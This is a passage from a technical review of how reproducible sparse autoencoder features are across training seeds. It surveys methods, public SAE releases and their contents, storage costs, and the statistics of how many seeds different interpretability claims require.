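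*Beyond SAEs* compares ConSDL with six SAE types on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, at three widths and three levels of sparsity, with three seeds each. ConSDL's matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of the six types but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gain was larger for feature strengths, whose correlation between runs averaged 0.78, 13.3% above the best alternative. This matters for ablation because ablation depends on where a feature is active. Reconstruction was similar across the methods.

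Without the penalty on similar directions, dictionaries of 12,288 features on CLIP scored 0.85 for agreement, higher than the 0.78 of the full method. But about 5,600 features were near-copies of others, compared with about one under the full method. Copies can raise the average because each copy of a reproducible direction can pair with a copy in the other run, so an agreement score is hard to judge without a count of duplicates.

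Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder also improved the guess but lowered agreement on Pythia. ConSDL's L1 penalty may explain the different outcome. With this penalty, the problem is convex for a fixed dictionary, so the solver can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The penalty also breaks ties between solutions that reconstruct equally well, which the five-step encoder's hard limit on active features doesn't do. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

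The solver requires more computation than an ordinary encoder. Each iteration takes at least as much work as the encoder does, and the solver must run for every activation, both in training and whenever someone uses the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* tested only small networks and leaves open whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

### Text written by the model

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when they are trained on text unlike the language model's own training data. They had each model generate text from an empty prompt, then trained pairs of TopK SAEs on that text with different seeds.

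Cho and colleagues match features by decoder direction alone, with a cut-off of 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, pairs of sparse autoencoders trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for pairs trained on collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, pairs trained on the model's own text shared 71%, no more than pairs trained on two of the three instruction collections.

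Ordinary web text did at least as well as text generated by the model itself in nearly every case. On Llama 3.2 3B, for example, overlap was 18% with the model's own text and 22% with either of two web collections. GPT-2 was the only exception among five models, with overlap half a percentage point higher for its own text than for one of the two collections. With a single pair of seeds per setting, differences that small are weak evidence. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is already diverse enough to cover what the models have learned. Their results support avoiding narrow or unfamiliar training text, but they don't justify the computation needed to generate around 100 million tokens.

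### Pooling several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues leave the training method alone and combine the results of many ordinary runs:

1. They collect the features of several independently trained SAEs and go through them one by one, dropping any whose decoder cosine with a feature already kept is 0.7 or more.
2. For each remaining feature, they estimate the reappearance probability from the same runs.
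3. They build a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

Any single run misses some intermediate features that other runs contain, and a pooled dictionary can include these in place of that run's unstable features. Pooling even a modest number of source runs produced a dictionary with few unstable features.

The new SAE reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. Its features were slightly easier to explain (an average score of 0.850, against 0.818) and slightly better at detecting known concepts (0.673, against 0.656). It did slightly worse on two tests that remove concepts by zeroing features. Gerasimov and colleagues say their method avoids the usual trade-off between stability and reconstruction only for pooled dictionaries, not for a single training run.

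The earlier *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) also combines independently trained SAEs. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, its simplest form keeps every feature from every run, so the dictionary grows with each run and contains many duplicates.

The source runs start independently, so a feature's reappearance across them is real evidence of convergence. But a small pool of runs overstates convergence. A feature with a 0.5 probability of reappearing in any given run will appear in all three other runs one time in eight, and selecting the highest-scoring features favours these lucky cases. The short training at the end also shifts some features towards directions that reappear less often. Comparing the finished dictionary with runs not used to build it would give an unbiased estimate of how often its features reappear. Building two dictionaries from separate sets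 of runs and comparing them would test the whole procedure.

### Rare features

Rarely active features agree least between seeds, so a method that helps only common features would leave much of the disagreement in place. The evidence on how these methods affect rare features is mostly indirect, but several methods probably make such features less likely to survive. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty removes about 90% of the dictionary, and weakly used features are the most likely to be removed. Gerasimov and colleagues select features for their pool by how often they recur, which favours frequently active ones. In Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs on Gemma, agreement improved for the features at the front of the order, which according to their theory are the most frequent ones.

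ConSDL has the best results for rare features, but they come only from artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* made some features far more common than others, up to a setting where the $n$-th feature's chance of selection was proportional to $1/n$. The ordinary SAE types recovered fewer of the true features as the imbalance and the number of features grew, while ConSDL recovered nearly all of them throughout. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. A breakdown by frequency would show whether the additional 5,000 include rare features.

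### Whether one run is ever enough

None of these methods removes the need to train with several seeds. Methods that worked in one setting have often failed in another. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder, for example, raised agreement only on artificial data. A group that applies a method to a new network has to train with at least two seeds to find out whether it worked. Even when it does, an average cosine similarity of 0.84 doesn't show which features will reappear in another run.

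Pooling comes closest to showing users of a single dictionary which features recur across seeds, because its builders have already trained SAEs on the extra seeds. If they publish each feature's reappearance probability, measured against fresh runs after the final training, anyone who downloads the dictionary gets the evidence from all those seeds without training an SAE.

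## What each released item lets another group check

A group that releases an SAE can publish anything from a single file of weights to a full record of the training. Some of the most useful items are smaller than a kilobyte, while the activations used to train a large collection of SAEs can fill thousands of hard drives.

### Final weights

With the dictionary's final weights and a copy of the network, another group can repeat a published experiment, relabel the features or test their effects in new ways. To find a particular feature, the group needs to know both its number and which dictionary it came from. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a Qwen3 language model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Feature 6159 was highly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. But the collection contains 544 SAEs (two for every layer of seven models), and each has its own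 feature 6159.

Paulo and Belrose list the feature for country names in US Supreme Court citations as number 12314 in their first Pythia SAE, and its poor match as number 6024 in the second. Both SAEs are public, so anyone can compare the two directions or test the explanation on new text.

Final weights are also enough to run standard tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides eight, including tests of reconstruction, explanation quality and the removal of unwanted concepts. For an SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 2B, the full set takes about two and a half hours to set up and then 110 minutes to run on one consumer graphics card.

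An SAE's weights alone don't always show how to run it. Some training libraries subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it, and others don't. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a study of how features influence one another, therefore runs each public SAE with the arithmetic of the library that trained it. A group that uses the wrong convention may see the wrong features activate and blame the published labels.

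Another group can't tell from an SAE's final weights whether a feature would reappear if the SAE were retrained with a new seed, because every feature consists of an encoder row, a bias and a decoder direction, whether it would reappear or not. Activation frequency and the wording of a label give only a rough indication. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Users can test whether steering with these SAEs' features works, but they would have to train a second SAE with a different seed to find out which features reappear.

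### Configuration and training code

A configuration file records settings such as the width, the learning rate and, ideally, the seed. The file for a 131,000-feature Pythia SAE in EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* is 805 bytes. A group that also has the training code and the data order can retrain the SAE.

A sensible first step for another group is to rerun the original training with the original seed. Most features should reappear at their original indices, with small differences from rounding. If they appear at different indices or are missing, the published recipe is probably incomplete. Once the rerun reproduces the original features, the group can change one thing at a time.

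The attribution-graph study trained eight SAEs per configuration, six with different starting weights and two as a pair for testing data order. Comparing the disagreement within the two sets shows how much each source of randomness contributes. The released code also pins the exact version of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library. Otherwise, a new tokenizer version could split the same text into different tokens, and an updated dataset could change which activations the SAE sees.

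Published settings also let other groups build on an experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order and listed the main settings. Ghosh and colleagues reused those settings to study how the amount of data affects SAEs, but took their text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, instead of the Pile. Their small-data SAEs would have differed from the released ones in both the amount and the source of text, so they trained their own full-data SAEs for comparison.

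Final weights may not show every step needed for retraining. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, and Karvonen and colleagues both multiplied activations by a constant before training, then absorbed that constant into the finished weights. Users can therefore feed in ordinary activations, but anyone retraining has to apply the scaling again and can't recover the constant from the weights alone.

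### Stored activations

An activation cache contains the vectors the SAE was trained on. Another group can use it to train new SAEs on the same input without running the larger network.

Another group can also use a cache to settle questions about preprocessing, such as whether Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAEs used the standardisation step that Brzozowski and Chung couldn't find in the public code.

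Filtering can matter just as much. The Qwen Team filtered out activations with extremely large values, which appeared mostly in two of the seven models and often at the first token of a text. Massive activations like these made many of the most important GPT-2 features depend on the seed. Another group that retrained a Qwen SAE without this filter might attribute the resulting differences to the seed.

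An activation cache covers only the saved layers, and measuring how a feature affects the network's predictions still requires the network. Training code usually shuffles activations, so another group can't use the cache to label features unless it records which token each vector came from.

The main obstacle is size. GPT-2 small produces 768 numbers per token at each layer, so at 2 bytes per number, 1 billion activations take up

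$$10^9 \times 768 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.5 \text{ TB}$$

An SAE with 16,384 features has an encoder and a decoder matrix of 768 × 16,384 weights each, plus a few biases. At 4 bytes per weight, that comes to

$$2 \times 768 \times 16{,}384 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.1 \text{ GB}$$

For an SAE with 32,768 features, the formula gives 201 MB, which matches the size of the weights file for one Pythia seed in EleutherAI's *sae_overlap*.

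| Item, for one layer of GPT-2 small | Size |
|---|---|
| Run configuration | About 1 KB |
| One SAE with 16,384 features | 0.1 GB |
| 1 billion tokens, stored as numbers of 2 bytes each | 2 GB |
| 96 SAEs with different seeds | 10 GB |
| 1 billion activations | 1,500 GB |

All 96 SAEs from Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment would therefore take up less than 1% of the space needed for the activations they were trained on. Storage is a poor reason for a group that has already trained several seeds to publish only one.

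Activation caches from larger networks are impractical to share. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 4 bytes, and 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB. They saved about 20 PiB in total, roughly 15,000 times the size of the GPT-2 cache. Even small projects may not publish their large files. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) has public code and result tables, but its trained SAEs and activation caches, about 50 GB, are available only on request.

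Many groups never keep a cache of activations. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, used each selected activation once and discarded it. Another group can usually regenerate the activations from the text, the exact version of the network and the sampling code. Stored as tokens, the text takes up 1/768 of the space of the GPT-2 activations, because each 2-byte token number replaces 768 2-byte activation values.

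This substitute doesn't work in every case:

- The text may be private. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Google's first Gemma models, and the Qwen Team used in-house data.
- The network may be private, or its owner may have withdrawn it.
- The code may not determine the order of the data. In Gemma Scope, several training jobs drew batches from a shared server at different speeds, so they didn't necessarily see the same data or see it in the same order. Rerunning the code wouldn't reproduce that timing.
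- The network may have written the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for chat models on the models' own answers to public prompts. Unless the group saves those answers or makes the generation repeatable, a rerun could produce different ones.
- Regenerating the activations may cost too much. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more.

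Rounding may also make regenerated activations differ slightly from the originals. This matters for reproducing the original SAE exactly, but much less for measuring overlap between seeds.

### Intermediate checkpoints

Checkpoints are copies of the weights from different points in training. A feature keeps its number within a run, so another group can follow it from one checkpoint to the next without having to match features. If feature 512 has a cosine similarity of 0.99 between two checkpoints, it had nearly stopped changing, whereas a value of 0.6 means it was still changing substantially.

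Karvonen and colleagues tested two types of SAE after 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many scores had made most of their improvement by 50 million tokens. The features may have taken longer to settle, since reconstruction often levels off well before dictionaries from different runs stop becoming more similar. With the weights from those six points, another group could check how long the features took to settle.

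The learning rate complicates this check. In SAEBench it falls to zero over the last 20% of training, so every feature changes more slowly after 400 million tokens, whether or not its direction has stabilized. Checkpoints from before that point are better evidence of whether a feature has settled.

A feature that has stopped changing can still be unique to its run, so checkpoints from two seeds are more informative than checkpoints from one. They show how the overlap between the two dictionaries changes during training. If the overlap is still rising at the end, longer training might bring the dictionaries closer together, but if it levelled off long before the learning rate fell, more of the same training probably won't increase it much.

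Some releases also include the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. EleutherAI's folder for the SAE with 131,000 features contains this state and the learning-rate schedule, so another group could continue the training. In *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, dams2005 published training code but removed the optimiser state from the checkpoints. Training can still continue from those weights, but the optimiser has to rebuild its running averages first. The common optimiser Adam keeps two such averages per weight, so including them at full precision roughly triples the size of a checkpoint.

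### Sweep results

A sweep shows whether the published setting is typical or the best of many. Suppose a group measures the overlap between seeds at six sparsity levels, and the true overlap is the same at all six. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest of the six results will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and readers who see only that result can't correct for the error.

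Choosing one setting can also reverse a comparison between types of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs did worse than the other types on five of eight tests. But wide ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features did best on a test of how well a single feature identifies a known concept. A paper that reported only this setting and test could make ReLU look like the best type.

When a released sweep includes the SAE weights, other groups can also check whether a finding depends on the sparsity setting. For layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* has five SAEs with about 65,000 features each. Their average numbers of active features are 21, 38, 68, 125 and 233. Someone who finds an interesting feature in one of these SAEs can look for it in the other four.

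Result tables are useful even without the weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* comes with a list of its experimental runs and its results as spreadsheet files, so readers can count the settings the study tried. Readers can't tell from such a list whether a group left out failed or early runs.

Researchers often run hyperparameter sweeps before the main training, and the released weights don't include the results. Lieberum and colleagues tried several values of a constant that controls how training adjusts the JumpReLU thresholds, then used 0.001 for every released SAE. Users therefore can't tell from the weights how much the features depend on that value.

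### Several trained seeds

With dictionaries from two or more seeds, another group can measure the overlap directly and choose its own matching rule. EleutherAI's *sae_overlap* (2024) includes the matching script and a notebook that draws the paper's figures. It also includes the finished matchings for the larger dictionaries, which take a long time to match.

The nine Pythia SAEs could help explain the gap between the 42% overlap on Pythia and the 75% on GPT-2. They total about 1.8 GB, so another group can download them, apply Gerasimov and colleagues' decoder-only rule and see how much of the gap remains.

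The decoder directions of the end-to-end SAEs in Braun and colleagues' paper differed greatly between seeds. A reader on a web forum wondered whether the encoder directions might still agree, so that the features would activate on the same inputs, and used released runs to check.

The reader couldn't find the SAEs for the other seeds and asked for them. The reader learned from a reply that every SAE in the paper was already on an experiment-tracking site, and that one of the analysis scripts listed the identifiers for each seed. The reader then compared the encoder directions, the decoder directions and the tokens on which the features activated.

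The tokens that activated end-to-end features overlapped much less across seeds than the tokens that activated ordinary SAE features. The reader also mostly reproduced the original decoder chart and concluded that the paper was right. To get these results, the reader had to leave out features that activated fewer than ten times, some of which had created a false peak of perfect agreement. The check needed no new training, but the reader could have done it sooner if the download page had listed the seeds.

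Dictionaries trained from several seeds are still not enough to show whether a matched feature keeps its meaning. Li tried to test this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. A feature got an object's name if at least half of its activity fell on that kind of object. For the median feature, the best-matching kind of object accounted for only 8% to 10% of the activity, so too few features got a name for the test to work. A better test would need more detailed annotations rather than more seeds.

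### What the main releases contain

Most large collections cover many layers and settings but have only one seed for each. The smaller *Boltz-1 SAEs* collection is an exception.

| Release | What varies | Seeds per setting | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Layer, place in the layer, width, sparsity | One | Google's pretraining text |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Layer, place in the layer, width, sparsity | Extra seeds at one width and sparsity | Google's pretraining text, plus chats |
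| SAEBench | Network, SAE type, width, sparsity | One | The Pile |
| EleutherAI | Network, layer, width, sparsity, SAE type | Nine in the main set-up | Public text collections |
| Qwen-Scope | Network, layer, sparsity, sometimes width | One | In-house text |
| *Boltz-1 SAEs* | Layer | Three | Inputs to a protein-structure model |

SAEBench is well suited to comparing SAE types because its SAEs are trained on the same data in the same order. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in it, covering seven types, three widths, two networks and six sparsity levels. That is exactly one SAE per combination, so none is repeated with a second seed. If a feature appears in the TopK dictionary but not in the ReLU one, the SAE type may be responsible, but the feature might also have been missing from a second TopK run.

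Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, has two SAEs for every layer of seven models. For five of the models, the two SAEs at each layer have the same width, but one has 50 active features and the other has 100, so users can study the effect of sparsity. For the other two models, one SAE has about 32,000 features with 50 active, and the other has about 128,000 with 100 active. Because both width and sparsity change, users can't tell which caused a difference between those two SAEs.

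Adding a second seed to a collection this large would take much more storage than in the GPT-2 example. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters has 64 layers with two SAEs each. At 4 bytes per weight, those 128 SAEs take up about 430 GB, and adding a second seed for all of them would double that. Publishing extra seeds for a few layers would need much less storage.

Similarly, Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, offers a wide range of widths and sparsity levels at four layers of each model, but extra seeds for only one combination of the two. Users can measure the overlap between seeds for that combination, but not whether it changes with width or sparsity. The extra seeds are easy to miss because the paper mentions them in a note under a table, and the model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, which describes the folders for one of the chat models, doesn't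 mention them.

*Boltz-1 SAEs*, an anonymous release for a protein-structure model, includes dictionaries trained from three seeds for each of 25 layers, with a full configuration for every run. Each dictionary has 2,048 features for activations of 384 numbers and takes up about 6 MB by the same formula, so all 75 fit in about 0.5 GB. Users can measure how the overlap between seeds changes from layer to layer across the whole network, which none of the three largest collections allows.

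### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

A missing seed record can affect other people's research. For example, all Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly share a seed, and Paulo and Belrose therefore doubt the good results that Balagansky and colleagues got from matching features between neighbouring layers.

Two SAEs of the same size and seed would normally start with identical weights, so feature 512 at layer 10 and feature 512 at layer 11 would begin as the same random direction. The activations at the two layers are also similar, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Training could therefore push both features towards the same concept. SAEs trained from different seeds might have divided up the same activations differently, so the matching may overstate how well independently trained SAEs would correspond from layer to layer.

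Paulo and Belrose learned about the shared seed from a private conversation, but another group can partly check it with the released weights by matching the features of two neighbouring layers and counting the pairs in which both features have the same index. If two dictionaries of 16,384 features had unrelated numbering, chance would produce about one such pair. Thousands of pairs would be strong evidence that the shared seed still affects the trained features.

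Even then, the features might have matched without the shared seed. To find out, someone would have to train SAEs for both layers from different seeds and repeat the matching. The original text is private, so the fairest test would train both a shared-seed pair and a different-seed pair on new text and compare the results.

The same problem affects comparisons within a single layer. Gemma Scope's five SAEs for layer 17 differ in sparsity but probably started from identical weights, since they have the same width. A feature that appears in all five is robust to changes in sparsity from that starting point, but it might still be missing from an SAE trained with a new seed.

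McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2's chat-model SAEs starting from the finished SAEs for the corresponding base models. This makes the two easy to compare, because a feature that changes little keeps its number. But because of the shared starting point, finding the same feature in both is not evidence that independent training runs would produce it.

McDougall and colleagues also built crosscoders, SAE-like models that cover several layers at once, starting from finished single-layer SAEs. After training, the directions in one crosscoder were still fairly similar to their starting values. They take this as a sign that the single-layer features were already a good approximation. The directions may also have stayed close to their starting values because training began there, as with the archetypal SAEs that shared a starting dictionary. Training a crosscoder from random weights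 and comparing its features with the released ones would help separate the two explanations.

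## How many seeds a claim needs

Some claims about features need only one dictionary. Others are predictions about dictionaries that nobody has trained yet, and testing them can take from one more seed to several dozen.

### The effect of a given direction

One dictionary is enough to test a claim such as "Adding this direction at layer 12 makes the model write about weddings." The claim is about one vector and one network, and training more SAEs changes neither. The test is the same wherever the direction came from. The experimenter needs to vary the prompts and the steering strength rather than the seed, and to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

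Removing a feature takes one more precaution. If the experimenter replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the network also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the measured effect mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

$$h' = h + W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ is the original list of feature strengths and $z'$ the edited one.

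Even a clean effect from intervening along a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction had two parts. One tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally dormant. Intervening along the direction changed the model's answer through a pathway the network hadn't been using. Retraining the SAE wouldn't necessarily expose this mistake, because it is in how the experimenter interprets the intervention.

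### "The network has a feature for X"

The claim that a model has a feature for X can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that some direction in the activations tracks X. One dictionary can support this if the researcher tests the feature on new texts, including some that resemble X without being X. The strong reading is that X is one of the units the network computes with. If so, SAEs trained from other seeds should tend to find it too, and testing that requires more than one dictionary.

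Suppose a feature has reappearance probability $p$. It turns up in all of $N$ further runs with probability $p^N$, and in none of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.5$ and $N = 5$, both are about 3%. To get a 95% upper limit on $p$ after $N$ runs without a match, we set the second expression to 0.05 and solve:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

The lower limit after a match in every run is $0.05^{1/N}$.

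| Further runs | If none has a match, $p$ is below | If all have a match, $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a feature's probability of reappearing in a new run is below 5%, or that it is above 95%, takes at least 59 further runs. Gerasimov and colleagues had 95 comparison runs for each feature, which is enough for both. With eight comparisons, Paulo and Belrose can't rule out that a feature found in only one run would reappear almost a third of the time.

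These limits assume that we know nothing about the feature beforehand. If someone has already measured how reappearance probabilities are distributed, a second seed is much more informative. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 10% of features were unstable, and at most 5% of those would match in a typical second run. Unstable features that match therefore make up at most 0.5% of the dictionary, while about 75% of all features match. So among the features that match once, fewer than one in a hundred are unstable and about two thirds are stable. This estimate depends on the new SAE resembling the ones already measured.

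Testing every feature in a dictionary also makes many features look unstable by chance. If each of the roughly 6,200 intermediate features on GPT-2 had a 0.5 probability of appearing in a new run, about 190 of them would be absent from all five further runs.

### "There is no feature for Y"

If a feature appears in half of all runs, any one dictionary has a 50% chance of missing it, so failing to find it once proves little. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the first dictionary counts as one of the runs if the researcher chose Y before looking. If 59 dictionaries all lack a feature for Y, one can say with 95% confidence that a new run has less than a 5% chance of containing one. With 16,384 features in each dictionary, that means searching nearly a million features.

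Even then, the claim is only about features. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent, because an SAE can spread a concept over several features. Training a simple classifier for Y on the raw activations tests more directly whether the network represents Y at all, and it doesn't require an SAE.

### "A tenth of the features are of kind Z"

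The share of a dictionary that belongs to some category can be more reproducible than the features themselves. If one run has a feature for words starting with "Tor" and the next has one for "wr" instead, the number of spelling features hasn't changed. A few runs may then be enough to estimate the share, but an estimate from one run can still be misleading. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the share of pairs that passed the ablation test in layer 6 of DINOv2 ranged from 11% to 15%, depending on which of the five SAEs supplied the first feature. On SigLIP it ranged from 37% to 46%.

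Published error bars may leave out variation between seeds. Li explains that the study's intervals come from resampling the features while keeping the trained SAEs fixed. They measure how much a result depends on which features Li sampled, and they would shrink with a larger sample even if the next seed gave a quite different share.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the share across runs with different seeds. A 95% interval for the average share extends about $9s$ either side of it with two seeds, $2.5s$ with three, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten. Adding a third seed narrows the interval far more than adding any later one. Song and colleagues report that two or three runs give a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC. This is plausible because PW-MCC averages over thousands of features, so it probably varies little between runs. Their result doesn't mean that three runs are enough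 to classify any single feature.

More seeds also can't remove a bias that all the runs share. For example, in Song and colleagues' artificial data, frequent concepts took up more than their share of the dictionary, and every seed would repeat that distortion. The share of a dictionary devoted to something is therefore a poor estimate of its share of the network's concepts, even when measured precisely.

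### "Method A finds better features than method B"

If each method is represented by a single SAE, a difference between methods can't be distinguished from a difference between seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how serious this problem is for SAEBench, using four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B that differed only in their number of levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from variation between seeds and between checkpoints, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

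On several of the other measures, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. That would happen three times in eight if all four variants were equally good and each seed's winner were random. A researcher who trained each variant once would have seen a winner, with no sign that another seed would have changed it.

The tests themselves also have random elements, such as which features they sample. To isolate these, Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

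| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature (113 datasets) | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading signal (500 features) | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one class but not others (50 features) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. These figures don't include variation between training seeds, so the gap between two methods must be even larger to be reliable.

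By this standard, some published gains are doubtful. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary beat an ordinary one by 0.017 at detecting concepts, which is about half the smallest reliable difference if they used the five-dataset test. The gain of 0.032 in explanation score is twice the threshold for that metric. The comparison is rough because Chanin measured the noise on a different network and SAE.

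If two methods are equally good, all runs of method A will beat all runs of method B one time in six with two seeds each, and one time in 20 with three. Three seeds per method is about the minimum for such a result to be good evidence that A is better. Detecting small differences takes many more seeds. A study needs about 17 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between seeds.

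### Nine seeds are nine draws

Nine SAEs form 36 pairs, but they don't provide 36 independent measurements of the overlap. Each SAE takes part in eight pairs, so one unusual run affects eight of the 36 results. In the worst case, the overlap of runs $i$ and $j$ depends only on how typical each run is:

$$O_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j$$

If the $a_i$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average over all pairs has variance $4\sigma^2/9$. Treating the 36 pairs as independent gives $2\sigma^2/36$, which is eight times too small and makes error bars about 2.8 times too short. Real data also contain variation specific to each pair, which reduces this underestimate. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats statistics from pairs of seeds as dependent. A simple way to account for the dependence is to leave out one SAE at a time, with all its pairs, and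 see how much the average changes.

Building a good pooled dictionary takes far fewer runs than classifying each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues say a mostly stable dictionary needs a modest number of source runs, and they show distributions for pools of 4, 10 and 96. Pools of four were enough to select mostly features with high estimated probabilities. Each of those estimates rests on only three comparisons, so many individual choices could be wrong even if most of the dictionary is stable.

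### What more runs cost

The 96 SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment processed 96 billion tokens in total, and Paulo and Belrose's nine processed 72 billion. Training ten seeds can take less than ten times the compute of training one, because several SAEs can train side by side on the same activations, which the network then has to produce only once.

By a rough count, running Gemma 2 2B up to layer 12 takes 2 billion arithmetic operations per token, and training an SAE with 16,384 features takes another 0.45 billion. Training five seeds on the same activations would therefore take about 1.7 times as much compute as training one. With 65,536 features, the factor rises to about 2.9 because the SAEs account for more of the total. Seeds trained this way differ only in their starting weights, as in the main studies.

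Another way to save compute is to train each SAE on less data. A budget of 500 million tokens covers one full run or ten runs of 50 million. But many features change with less data. Only 29% of the BatchTopK features that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 50 million Gemma tokens strictly matched the full-data reference. Ten short runs therefore measure how reproducible short runs are, and would probably underestimate the reproducibility of a full-length SAE.

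If a feature of the full-length SAE has a close match in a short run with a new seed, that is good evidence that the feature recurs. A missing match is inconclusive, because the short run may have stopped too early to learn the feature.

The short runs should also use a random sample of the activations, because an SAE trained on a more selective sample differs from the original in its recipe as well as its seed. Ghosh and colleagues tried picking activations that lie far apart, to cover more variety with less data. At 5 million tokens, this raised the average length of the training activations on Gemma by 29%. Explanation scores were higher than with random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. Ghosh and colleagues advise researchers to fit the amount of data to the purpose, and to check reproducibility explicitly when they study individual features.

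Retraining only the SAE at the layer the claim is about saves the most training. In a collection with one SAE for each of 26 layers, adding four seeds requires four more SAEs at one layer, compared with 104 across all layers. The result then applies only to that layer, because the overlap between seeds varies with depth.

A collection with one seed per layer may also allow a rough check of stability without any training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features on GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer's SAE. Such matches could help researchers decide which features to trust first, but only if the neighbouring SAEs started from different seeds, and those in Gemma Scope reportedly didn't.

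### Should consistency be a standard?

Song and colleagues want anyone who designs, benchmarks or shares SAEs to report PW-MCC alongside reconstruction and sparsity. For a one-off applied project with an established type of SAE, they accept that longer training or a wider sweep may be a better use of the budget, but they want the project to list the missing score as a limitation. Their 2025 preprint made a broader claim, calling consistency "an essential evaluation criterion".

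One of their main arguments is that labels take work to produce and researchers could reuse them if features recurred. They tested this on two TopK runs on Pythia 160M by asking GPT-4.1 to rate the similarity of the explanations for matched features from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of the dictionary, averaged 8.3. Pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average covers just 20 pairs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most labels would carry over and a sizeable minority wouldn't.

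In the preprint, Song and colleagues also argue that when outsiders can't see the training text, recurrence across runs gives them at least some reason to think that a feature isn't an accident of one run. This applies to Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, whose training text is private.

Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, a feature can still be useful if another run lacks it. Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is attainable, citing a PW-MCC of about 0.80, and that a useful breakdown becomes more useful when its parts are stable. Their second argument is stronger, because an average of 0.80 leaves room for many features without a counterpart and so doesn't show that the breakdown is unique. Paulo and Belrose's view gives no reason to leave out the overlap between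 runs, which their own paper measures. The two groups disagree more about how to interpret a dictionary than about what to publish with it.

Others worry that requiring stability would hold back exploration. Song and colleagues agree that features from a single run are worth exploring, and ask for measured stability only when someone makes a stronger claim, such as one about causes or safety. This division seems sensible. If a feature suggests a hypothesis about legal citations, and the researcher can then test it on the network without the SAE, the seed matters only if the published conclusion is about the feature itself.

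Another objection is that circuits and other higher-level structures matter more than individual features. Song and colleagues answer that a circuit is hard to validate if its features change between runs. This is true of circuits defined by particular features. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds occupy much the same region of activation space, so a description based on regions might be reproducible even where one based on features isn't.

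Some expect the field to settle on more consistent methods without a formal standard. Song and colleagues think shared measures would speed this up, because researchers still under-report instability. Most of the large public collections have only one seed per setting, which supports their point about under-reporting.

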